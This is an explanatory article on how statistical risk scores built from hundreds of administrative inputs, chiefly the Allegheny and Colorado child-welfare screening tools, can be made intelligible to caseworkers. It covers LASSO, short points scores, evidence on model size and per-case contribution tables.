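# Making risk scores built from hundreds of inputs understandable to frontline public service staff

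## What these tools are and why hundreds of inputs make them hard to follow

In public services, a risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from official records to rank people or families by the chance of some later event. Job centres use these scores to identify jobseekers who may stay unemployed for a long time, and benefit offices use them to choose claims for checking. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that police officers, judges and parole boards increasingly work with them too. Most staff who receive the scores are caseworkers and clerks with no training in statistics, and a single score can rest on several hundred recorded facts. The fullest field evidence on how staff cope with models of that size comes from child protection, mostly in a few counties in Pennsylvania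 and Colorado.

In American child protection, staff use the risk score early in a case. Someone, often a teacher or a police officer, reports suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener then decides whether to send the report for investigation ("screen in") or only record it ("screen out"). In Colorado, a small team usually makes this decision together on the next weekday morning. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, watched teams in Larimer County spend five to ten minutes on each case, including a minute or two of discussion before the decision. In Douglas County, an outer suburb of Denver, Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts covering 207 reports, which took about 12 minutes each on average and ranged from 1 to 40.

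A team might have ten minutes, a written report from a school, and a tool that shows a score of 15 on a scale from 1 to 20. They know that a higher number means more risk. If they remember their training, they also know that the number comes from past records, and they can find a percentage in the corner of the screen. But they don't know why this family got a 15 rather than a 7. In *Better Together?*, a randomised trial of the Larimer tool, Grimon and Mills (2026) report that workers knew the inputs and the predicted outcome but received no explanation of why a score was high or low.

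### How the records become a 15

These tools use administrative records, such as past reports to the hotline, foster care placements, benefit payments and dates of birth. A model needs the same list of numbers for every child, so developers write rules that turn the records into factors. A factor (data scientists say "feature" or "input") is one piece of recorded information that the model uses, such as a child's age. Zytek and colleagues found that screeners already used the word "factor".

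A single type of fact can produce many inputs. For the Douglas County tool, described in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) coded many facts separately for the child in question, other children, parents, other adults and alleged perpetrators. They often coded them again by period: the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and anything earlier. With five roles and five periods, "past allegations" becomes 25 factors. The full list has 460 factors, of which 218 concern public benefits, 155 child welfare history, 51 age and gender, 26 the people named in the current report and 10 open cases.

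Developers then set a weight for each factor by training the model on past cases whose outcome the agency already knows. In the Colorado tools, the outcome being predicted, called the prediction target, is removal of the child from home within two years of the report. The Douglas County developers trained their model on about 155,000 records, each pairing one child with one report. The method is a form of logistic regression. The model multiplies each factor's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses a curve to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive weight raises the probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero has no effect.

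Ordinary logistic regression gives a weight to every factor, useful or not, and with hundreds of factors some of those weights will reflect accidents in the training data. The Allegheny and Colorado developers settled on a variant, LASSO regression, that adds a charge for weight. It finds the set of weights that makes this total as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

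Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights on the n factors, the vertical bars mean "ignore any minus sign", and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of weight, which the developers tune. If even a tiny weight on a factor would add more to the penalty than it takes off the prediction error, the best weight is exactly zero and the factor drops out. A higher λ drops more factors.

Developers may consider far more inputs than the final model uses. For version 2 of the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, started with 451 factors, and LASSO gave weights to 126 of them. The figures usually given for the Colorado tools, 460 in Douglas and 461 in Larimer, are the numbers of inputs that went into training. LASSO's penalty on weights also improved accuracy. Given one child who later went into care and one who did not, plain logistic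 regression gave the first child the higher score about 64 percent of the time in the Allegheny test data, and LASSO did so about 76 percent of the time.

The last step turns the probability into a rank. Developers sort the past records by predicted probability and divide them into twenty equal groups, so the lowest 5 percent get a 1 and the highest 5 percent get a 20. A 15 means that the child's predicted risk is higher than in roughly 70 percent of those records and lower than in roughly 25 percent. When a report names several children, the main score shown is the highest of their scores.

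Ranks don't show how unevenly the probabilities rise. On the screens in the Larimer trial, the predicted chance that a child would be removed to foster care within two years was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. By the model's estimate, about 86 of every 100 children who score 15 will not enter foster care in that time. Anyone who reads 15 out of 20 as "75 percent" overestimates the chance about fivefold. The chance rises by about 14 percentage points over the fourteen steps from 1 to 15, and by another 34 over the five steps from 15 to 20. Grimon and Mills report that workers in the trial knew the scale was uneven, but the workers seem to have talked only about the 1-to-20 number.

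The same score can also represent different levels of risk in different counties. When researchers recorded the Douglas County meetings, a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance of removal. In the test data for version 2 of the Allegheny tool, about 55 percent of referrals with a score of 20 ended in a placement. Douglas County's cut-offs are based on the whole Denver area, and its families are at lower risk than those elsewhere in the area, so low scores are more common there.

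The percentage also measures something narrower than most people would want to know. An agency and a court decide on removal, and harm can happen without it. The Allegheny model was trained only on reports that screeners had sent for investigation, so strictly it estimates the chance of removal if someone investigates. Removal is still a reasonable stand-in for harm. Grimon and Mills compared the Larimer scores with hospital records that the developers had never had, and found that children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment.

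### The Allegheny and Colorado tools

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Screeners there could already look up a family's history across several agencies, but according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that history ran to hundreds of data elements per case, and staff found it hard to use them systematically. The county introduced the score to condense them. The county's Department of Human Services wrote in April 2024 that before the tool, screeners had sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means risk as the model measures it, so the figures show how far screeners' decisions differed from the model's scores but do not by themselves show which were right.

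According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), Version 1 of the tool used more than 100 factors and gave each child two scores, one for removal and one for a repeat report. Version 2, which replaced it in late 2018, kept only the removal score. It also added birth records and dropped public benefit records, which had changed too much to match the older data. A third version followed.

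Under the rules the county described in 2024, the screener sometimes sees a label instead of a number. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and no child is under 7, it shows a low-risk label and the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. The tool plays no part in reports of abuse or severe neglect, which staff must investigate (ACLU, *The Devil is in the Details*). In 2026, the county's web page (Allegheny County DHS, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) still described the tool as in use. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a new journal study of its effect on racial disparities.

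The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, whose director led the Allegheny work, built both Colorado tools. Douglas County began using its tool in screening meetings in February 2019. Larimer County's trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, after which the tool became available for every child. Neither county attached Allegheny-style defaults to the score. Larimer teams did not have to open the tool, though a score appears in their notes for at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Douglas teams normally reach a preliminary decision before looking at the score.

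Other child welfare tools vary in size and how long they have lasted. Allegheny County DHS (2020) uses 59 factors in Hello Baby, which identifies families with newborns to offer them support. Oregon DHS (2019) described a hotline tool that drew on the state's child welfare records and used no text or voice data. Oregon dropped it in 2022, and Grimon and Mills cite the case when discussing fears of built-in bias. Los Angeles County and Arapahoe County, Colorado, were using similar decision aids in 2024, according to Allegheny County DHS.

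### Why so many factors are hard to follow

The number of inputs is the most obvious obstacle. Douglas County teams spent about three minutes per report on the family's past records, which would allow 0.4 seconds for each of 460 factors. Even the 126 weighted factors in Allegheny's version 2 would get about a second and a half each. To follow a weighted sum, staff would also have to keep track of the size and direction of every term. Screeners do weigh risk factors against protective ones when they discuss a case, but only the few that stand out. The score exists because staff could not work through hundreds of records in the time they had, and giving them the full list of factors behind it would recreate that problem.

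Overlapping inputs make the list longer without making it more informative. The weighted factors in Allegheny's version 2 include counts of the reports naming the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, plus a marker for any earlier report. One report last month changes all four. A screener reading the list would see one event as four separate reasons, and the weight on any one of them would be little guide to how much the event mattered. The Larimer model used the child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands. Zytek and colleagues point out that an age band can then appear to matter a great deal while age itself appears not to.

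Some factors describe the paperwork more than the family. Allegheny's version 2 gives weight to whether the call came in the morning, whether the father's education is missing from the birth record, and whether the child already had an identification number in the county's system. A zero can mean "none" or "no data", so the developers added factors to flag the gaps. Using such factors in a model is sensible, since anything correlated with the outcome can improve a prediction, but they are strange reasons for a family's score. One Larimer screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the score and could not imagine how that was protective. Perhaps families with sparse records tend to have had little earlier contact with the agency, but a screener would have to guess that.

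Some inputs also come from records that workers do not normally read. Douglas County's procedure tells teams to look through child welfare history and court records. Benefit records are not on that list, yet they supply 218 of the model's 460 factors. Teams also read about parents' criminal cases, which the model does not use, and Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers largely lost track of this difference. The problem is smaller in Larimer, where workers could look up nearly everything the model used, though it is doubtful that they could do so for every family in ten minutes.

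The remaining obstacle is that the Colorado models do not use the current allegation, which would be a problem even with a short list of inputs. In Larimer, the text of the call never reaches the state servers where the model runs, so the team would see the same score of 15 whether the school had reported a black eye or a missed lunch. Trainers there used the example of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whom the team must send for investigation whatever the score. The Douglas model does use the number of people in each role on the report, but not what they allegedly did.

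Version 1 of Allegheny's tool left out the allegation, which screeners had long relied on. This may have made the score less believable to them, so version 2 includes allegation categories such as neglect and physical maltreatment. These categories still leave out who saw a bruise and how far that person can be trusted. The score and the team's own judgment therefore rest on partly different facts, and a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong.

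These obstacles have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately. A model with fewer factors would be quicker to read and could have less overlap, but if it left out the allegation, its score would not reflect the black eye any more than the score from a model with 460 factors would.

### Opacity is not the same as secrecy

A risk score is opaque when a worker cannot tell why a case received it. Secrecy, which people often blame for this, is sometimes part of the cause. The full list of candidate factors for the Larimer tool is public, but under an agreement between the designers and the county, nobody else knows which of them LASSO kept. Allegheny is much more open, having published the 126 weighted factors of version 2 and offered the weights on request. Yet its screeners did not know what data went into the score or how the model weighted it, according to an interview study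 by Kawakami and colleagues that Allegheny County DHS summarises. Full disclosure in Larimer would help an auditor but do little for a team that has only ten minutes.

Technical complexity is also a weak explanation for why these tools are hard to follow. A random forest, which the developers considered in all three counties, combines the results of many decision trees (500 in the Allegheny version), and nobody could follow that by hand. LASSO, by contrast, produces a sum that someone could check with a calculator. The Douglas County developers preferred it to a somewhat more accurate method partly because it was easier to interpret, and the Allegheny developers liked that it was easier to implement and debug. Those benefits go mainly to the people who maintain the model. Zytek and colleagues conclude from their work with screeners that even simple regression models confuse users, and that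 it may matter most whether the factors themselves make sense.

Lack of training accounts for more of the difficulty. All Douglas County caseworkers had three hours of training that left out the technical details, and some still did not know which records the tool used or what the score meant. Better training could fix that by teaching them that the score predicts removal, that it is based on past records, and that a score of 15 means about a 14 percent chance of removal in Larimer. But training cannot tell them which facts gave a particular family a 15, because those differ from case to case.

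Transparency means disclosing that staff use a tool, what data goes into it, how its makers built it and how well it performs. Intelligibility is how well a particular user can understand and use what the county discloses. The Allegheny methodology report by Vaithianathan and colleagues does well on transparency, with accuracy figures for Black and non-Black children and a table of weighted factors. One entry in that table is ACJ_1_PER_PRNT, the percentage of months in the past year that a parent spent in the county jail. A screener in the middle of a shift probably can't use an entry like that, though a statistician can.

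Plainer wording can misstate what a score predicts. Allegheny County DHS describes its score on its public page as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from home.

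## Deciding how many inputs the tool needs

Developers choose how many factors a risk score uses, even when software selects the factors. The 126 factors in Allegheny's version 2 are the ones LASSO kept when the developers tuned it for accuracy. Their methodology report gives no accuracy figure for a version with 10 or 20 factors, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the others add. An agency should know how much accuracy it would lose by using fewer. Research on short models suggests the loss is often small, though little of that research used child protection records.

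### The argument for models a person can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for short models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to the common practice of keeping a model too complicated to follow and adding a second one to explain its results. The second model can't match the first everywhere, because if it did, the organisation could discard the first and use the second alone.

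Rudin would have agencies start with an interpretable model, one whose form its developers have restricted so that users can follow it. For tables of records, developers usually aim for sparsity, which means using few enough inputs that a person can see how they work together. Rudin cites an old psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Allegheny's weighted sum is simple in form but exceeds that limit by more than a hundred inputs.

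Two of Rudin's practical reasons come from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor that in themselves. A judge who can't see the calculation may not know this, and can't tell how much the missing fact should change the score. Larimer County's teams have the same problem with the current allegation. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

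Rudin argues that a short model isn't necessarily less accurate than a long one, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When Rudin's team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

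### Many models can fit about equally well

There is also a theoretical reason to expect short models to do well. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of the set of such models, which contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

L is the prediction error, f* is the best model, and ε (epsilon) is the extra error someone is willing to accept. The set can be large even with very little data per person. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment that produced 350 nearly optimal models of reoffending from six yes-or-no facts about each person.

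*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this should favour simplicity. Data about people are noisy, so two families with identical records can have different outcomes. A complicated model does worse on new cases because it has partly fitted the noise in the old ones, so analysts turn to simpler kinds of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well. If simple models can also closely approximate complicated ones, some of those that perform about equally well are likely to be simpler still. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which such a model must exist.

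A particular county's records may not meet those conditions. Even if they do, approximating a finished model with a simpler one will probably make it less accurate, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). It is better to search for a good short model from the start.

A short score also doesn't have to be a plain weighted sum. Rudin considers ordinary linear models too simple for many problems. A single weight on age makes predicted risk rise or fall by the same amount every year, but the actual risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Splitting age into bands with separate points lets the score follow that pattern, but adds a few lines.

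### How a computer learns a points score

Medicine has used short scores for decades. CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9 percent and a total of 6 to 18.2 percent. A panel of experts chose those points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe a method called RiskSLIM that learns them from data. It looks for the points that minimise

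average prediction error + C₀ × (number of inputs used)

Every weight must be a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The error for one case is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the case's total and y is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest errors. C₀ is the penalty for each input used. If C₀ is 0.01 and adding "parent in jail" would reduce the average error by only 0.008, that input stays out. Unlike LASSO's penalty, C₀ is the same whether an input gets one point or five, so it doesn't shrink the weights on useful inputs.

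Developers can also set a hard limit on the number of inputs, allow only one of two overlapping facts, or cap the number of age bands. The drawback is the size of the search, since just ten candidate inputs with eleven possible weights each give about 26 billion combinations. RiskSLIM discards whole groups of combinations once it can show that they don't contain the best one. When it finishes, it can prove that no better score exists within the rules. If that score is still poor, the developers know their rules were too strict.

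A faster approach is to run LASSO with a heavy penalty and round the weights. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) explain in *FasterRisk* why this works badly. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half the inputs and gives the first the same weight as the next two. The heavy penalty also distorts the weights before they are rounded. FasterRisk instead adds inputs one at a time up to a limit, k, keeping several of the best partial models at each stage. It then swaps inputs to find other models that do almost as well, and tries multiplying each set of weights by various amounts before rounding.

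The result is a pool of scores for people to choose from. On data about breast lesions, Liu and colleagues show two five-item scores that differ mainly in that the first uses an oval shape and the second uses an extra age threshold. Their AUCs on new cases were 0.853 and 0.859. AUC is the share of pairs of cases that a model ranks correctly, the same measure on which LASSO reached 76 percent in Allegheny. An agency with a pool like this could ask screeners which version makes sense to them.

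In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build a score from simple threshold rules, such as "aged 60 or over". Each new rule corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the program then merges rules that use the same threshold. On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, the scores averaged 17.0 rules, against 41.4 for AutoScore, an older method. Their AUCs were between 0.003 and 0.025 below those of XGBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, but plain logistic regression also did slightly better than the new scores on three of the four tasks. The published example uses decimals such as 0.3 and 1.6, which are harder to add up in a meeting than whole numbers. None of the data came from social services.

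### A five-item score worked by hand

Suppose a county had used its data to build the following score, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The items and points are invented. The last column is for a two-year-old who has been the subject of three reports this year and whose father spent part of the spring in jail.

| Fact in the records | Points | This child |
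|---|---:|---:|
| Child is under 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more reports about the child in the past year | 2 | 2 |
| Child has been in foster care before | 3 | 0 |
| A parent was in the county jail in the past year | 1 | 1 |
| No earlier report about anyone in the household | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

The computer would also have learned two numbers for turning the total into a probability, here 7 and 2:

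risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − 7)/2))

For a total of 5, the exponent is 1, and the risk is 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27 percent. Staff would never do this calculation, because the county would print the risk for each total.

| Total | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk | 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 62% |

If a screener finds that the jail record belongs to another man with the same name, they can subtract one point and read 18 percent. They can also see that the list doesn't include what the caller reported today, so they know to weigh that separately.

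The score's weaknesses are just as easy to see. It has only eleven possible totals, so thousands of different families will get the same one. If the county can investigate the top quarter of reports and the cutoff falls among families with 4 points, staff will need another way to choose among them. The total also would not change if a parent had recently overdosed.

### What extra inputs buy

The most famous test of many inputs against few is the Fragile Families Challenge. It asked researchers to predict outcomes for children at age 15, using data that a study of several thousand American families had collected from the child's birth to age 9. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that the data had 12,942 variables for 4,242 families, although 2,358 had the same value for everyone. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik,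 Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams built models for six outcomes, and that the best models were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

Even the best predictions were weak. On the R² scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports top scores of about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and 0.06 or below for the other four outcomes.

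Six outcomes could have been an unlucky selection, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with more than 15,000 candidate inputs and up to 15,160 models per outcome. The median R² was 0.03. The median gain in R² from using the winning model instead of a regression on a single input was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where extra inputs had more potential to help, the median gain was 0.06. For 31 percent of outcomes, the single-input regression did better than the winning model.

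These results are weaker evidence against a 126-factor hotline tool than they appear. Cantrell and colleagues trained on about 2,000 families, too few to learn much from rare facts, and their procedure picked at most 50 inputs for any model. They also predicted six years ahead, which leaves a lot of time for events that no past record could contain. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions fail. Hotline tools predict two years ahead and are trained on tens of thousands of records, so extra inputs could plausibly help them more.

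A Dutch competition came closer to those conditions. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes teams predicting who would have a child within three years, some of them using government registers with about 4 million people in the training data. The competition scored models with F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. A baseline using a few demographic facts, such as age, education and the age of the youngest child, scored 0.19, while the best register model scored 0.59. F1 depends on the cutoff a model uses for predicting a birth, so the baseline may rank people better than its score suggests. The result is still the strongest recent evidence that a rich set of administrative records can beat a short list of inputs.

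The same competition had a survey version, in which a single question about whether people intended to have children scored 0.64. The best survey model scored 0.76, and only 38 percent of the submitted models beat the single question. The registers did not record intentions. One directly relevant fact can be as useful for prediction as many indirect ones, and for a hotline the current allegation may be that fact.

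COMPAS, the usual example from criminal justice, has a questionnaire of 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Rudin reported in 2018 that a model with three rules, using only a defendant's age and number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS or making staff ask 137 questions. It is weaker evidence that the questions themselves are uninformative, since a better model might have predicted better from the same answers.

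Allegheny's version 2 report provides the most direct evidence from child protection. Vaithianathan and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 32,224 records and tested them on another 13,577. They also checked which reports each model would flag under an early form of the county's high-risk rule.

| Method | AUC | Share of flagged reports followed by placement | Share of all placements flagged |
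|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.640 | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 46.2% | 57.4% |

(The report's own prose gives somewhat lower placement rates for flagged reports, 43 percent for LASSO and 44.8 percent for the random forest, without explaining the difference.)

The last three AUCs are too close to tell apart, since each has a margin of error of about 0.012. Hundreds of linked decision trees performed almost no better than a weighted sum. The two tree methods caught a few more of the eventual placements, partly because they flagged slightly more reports. Plain regression's low score is surprising with that many training records, though heavy duplication among the inputs may be part of the reason.

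The developers compared four methods, and their smallest reported model had 126 inputs, so the comparison did not test short models. The table supports choosing a weighted sum over a random forest, but it doesn't show whether a model with 15 inputs would have reached 0.75 or 0.68.

### The case for keeping hundreds

Agencies that already hold the data have good reasons to use it. Allegheny County DHS argues that checklists filled in by staff can miss relevant facts because they must be brief, that they often include subjective items, and that staff make mistakes in completing them. An automated model's inputs come from existing records, so even the 127th takes none of a screener's time. Because nobody has to retype those records during the call, Rudin's point about typing errors applies much less to a hotline tool than to COMPAS, though the records may still be wrong.

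The county's main evidence comes from California, where researchers compared the 7 percent of children whom an automated model rated as highest risk with an equally large group rated highest by Structured Decision Making, a widely used checklist. In the model's group, 74.9 percent of children were later placed in foster care, compared with 50.3 percent in the checklist's group. Abuse allegations were confirmed for 33.0 percent of the model's group and 12.8 percent of the checklist's.

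That is a big difference, but the tools differed in more than length. Staff had to enter the facts for the checklist, and the automated model used weights fitted to data. A ten-item score that a computer fills in from the same records would share the automated model's advantages. The California comparison is a good argument for automation but gives little evidence about whether an automated model needs hundreds of inputs.

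Small gains can still add up. Allegheny's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day, or at least 20,000 in a year of 250 working days. If extra inputs corrected 1 decision in 100, that would affect at least 200 reports a year. But an agency might do more good by spending the money elsewhere. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies this question for job centres, using a mathematical model and records of German jobseekers.

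Suppose an office wants to find the 20 percent of jobseekers who will be out of work longest, and has enough staff to screen 20 percent of all jobseekers. Under the formula from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, a model with an R² of 0.25 would find about 44 percent of them. Raising R² to 0.30 would bring that to about 46 percent, while keeping the old model and screening 25 percent of jobseekers would bring it to about 51 percent. Improving the model is therefore better value only if it costs much less than the extra screening. The result doesn't carry over neatly to child protection, because the formula assumes that unnecessary screening does no harm, and an unnecessary investigation can do a lot of harm.

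Extra inputs also take ongoing work to maintain, because any data source can change. Between versions 1 and 2, Allegheny lost the benefit records. It also lost most of its behavioural health factors because the way services recorded diagnoses had changed. A model with eight inputs from two databases would give the county less to check.

Even when a model uses only a few inputs, those inputs may be hard to understand. Allegheny's weighted list includes a marker for whether the birth record is missing information on the mother's smoking before pregnancy, and another for neighbourhoods with a poverty rate between 10 and 20 percent. An algorithm designed only to pick five predictive inputs could pick both. Screeners could then add up the score in their heads but still be unable to explain it to a parent. Later experiments have tested the separate question of whether showing people fewer inputs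 helps them catch a model's mistakes.

On balance, a short automated score looks like the better starting point, and more inputs should be added only if they are shown to improve the score enough to justify including them. The Dutch registers suggest that they sometimes will. An agency can test this on its own records with a few weeks of a data scientist's time.

### A procedure for choosing the size

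1. **Clean the list of candidates before fitting anything.** Ask screeners to mark factors they could not explain, and remove them or rewrite them. Count facts rather than columns, so that overlapping counts of the same reports don't pass for separate inputs.

2. **Separate the data by family and by time.** Version 1 of Allegheny's tool had a reported AUC of 0.769 to 0.783, which the developers later found was too high because some siblings were in both the training and the test data. The work on German jobseekers in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) is a good pattern for time: the model learned from 2010 and 2011, 2012 served for validation, and the test used 2015. Choose the size on one set and report its accuracy on another, since the winner of a large contest usually owes something to luck.

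3. **Fit models of rising size.** Try 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 inputs, and then everything. RiskSLIM can find the best score at each size if the list of candidates is short, and FasterRisk can handle longer ones. The one-input model matters because it shows how much of the accuracy comes almost free.

4. **Plot accuracy against the number of inputs.** Include margins of error, and draw a second curve for the decision staff will make, such as the share of later placements among the reports the tool would flag. Two models with the same AUC can flag different families.

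5. **Repeat the plot for subgroups.** Allegheny's LASSO model had an AUC of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for others, and a shorter model could widen or narrow that gap. Infants, teenagers and families with little recorded history also need their own curves. A factor that matters only for infants will barely move the overall line, so a strict limit could remove it unnoticed.

6. **Write down why the agency accepted the size it chose.** Decide before seeing the curves how much accuracy it would give up for a model staff can follow. This is the ε in the definition of equally good models, and managers should set it with screeners, because it is a judgment about families and staff time. The record should name the sizes tried, the subgroup results and the person who signed it off. An invented entry might read: "We chose 12 factors. The 126-factor version would have flagged about 15 more children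 a year who later entered care. Screeners could explain all 12 factors, and we will repeat the test next October."

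## Working out the reasons for a single score

A screener can see the reasons for a five-item points score directly, but a weighted sum of 126 factors needs some processing first. The usual result is a list of contributions, the amounts by which each factor moves a case's prediction above or below a reference value. The list is a local explanation because it explains one family's score, not the model's general behaviour. Calculating the contributions takes little arithmetic for the weighted sums in Allegheny and Colorado. Most of the difficulty comes from the factors' names and from what a short list leaves out.

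### Making the inputs readable

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) looked back on projects in five fields, including the Larimer County work, and again traced most of the screeners' confusion to the factors themselves. A screener has to stop and decode a factor such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", even though the factor names were already in English.

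"Interpretable" is a vague standard. Of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 gave even a brief definition, and only one had measured interpretability with users. Zytek and colleagues instead propose a taxonomy that distinguishes several properties. The table applies the ones that matter most to a screener, with some invented examples.

| Property | What it requires | Fails | Passes |
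|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words and codes the user knows | ACJ_1_PER_PRNT | Share of the past year a parent spent in the county jail |
| Human-worded | The phrasing users would choose | Child has siblings: FALSE | Child has no siblings |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity people can reason about | Logarithm of the number of referrals | Number of referrals |
| Meaningful | A believable link to the outcome | Two parents' dates of birth are missing | Child has been in foster care |
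| Trackable | A path back to the raw record | Parent was in jail | Parent was in jail (booking of 3 March) |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recompute the value | Referrals over time | Referrals in the past 12 months |

Developers convert records into numbers for the model, and someone has to convert many of those numbers back to explain a score. A regression can't use a word such as "stepfather", so developers replace the field "relationship to child" with a column of zeros and ones for each possible answer. The display should merge those columns back into one field, and show "4 referrals" where the model received a rescaled value such as 0.7. It can also add separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into a total, and use age bands that match how people think about children, such as infant and toddler. Standard machine-learning libraries mostly handle conversion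 into the model's format. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts data and explanations in both directions.

Screeners in Larimer asked for true statements instead of true/false codes, and the final version of the tool used them. Such statements need careful wording when records are incomplete. FALSE under "child has siblings" may mean only that nobody entered a sibling, so "no siblings on record" is safer than "child has no siblings". Software also often fills in a missing value with an average, which the display should mark as "not recorded".

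Each line should also link to its source. If the software keeps the identifiers of the records behind "4 earlier referrals", a screener can open all four and notice that one concerns another family. A count of zero has no records to open, so the display can name the databases the software searched.

Some factors, such as the missing dates of birth, lack a believable link to the outcome. The agency has to deal with these when it chooses the model's inputs, because better wording won't help.

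### Contributions in a weighted sum

For a linear model, the calculation for each factor is

contribution = weight × (this case's value − average value)

Suppose each earlier referral has a weight of 0.3, the average child has had one, and this child has had four. The contribution is 0.3 × (4 − 1) = +0.9. A yes-or-no input works the same way, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an earlier foster placement has a weight of 1.0 and 20 percent of referred children have had one, the contribution is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.8 for a child who has had a placement and 1.0 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.2 for a child who hasn't. Not having had a placement can therefore also be a reason for a child's score.

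Explaining a score by comparison with an average can produce odd-looking results. Zytek and colleagues describe a child in Larimer whose two past referrals lowered the score because the average referred child had more. A screener who sees "2 past referrals" under protective factors needs to know that the child was compared with that average.

The units are log-odds, the scale of the weighted sum before the curve converts it into a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50 percent, and negative log-odds mean a lower probability. Here is a complete, invented example.

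| Item | Contribution | Running total | Risk at that total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference | | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Earlier referrals | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Earlier placement | +0.8 | −1.3 | 21.4% |
| Child is an infant | +0.6 | −0.7 | 33.2% |
| Benefit history | +0.2 | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| No named perpetrator | −0.3 | −0.8 | 31.0% |
| All remaining factors | −0.2 | −1.0 | 26.9% |

The reference of −3.0 is the model's total for an imaginary case with the average value of every factor. This total corresponds to a risk of 4.7 percent, which is usually lower than the average risk of all referred children because of the curve's shape.

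The table also shows why the first item, earlier referrals, should not be labelled "+6 percentage points". Adding them first raises the risk from 4.7 to 10.9 percent, but removing them after all the items have been added lowers it from 26.9 to 13.0 percent, a drop of 14 points. Their contribution in log-odds is 0.9 either way. A display can show each item's log-odds as the length of a bar and give a percentage only for the total.

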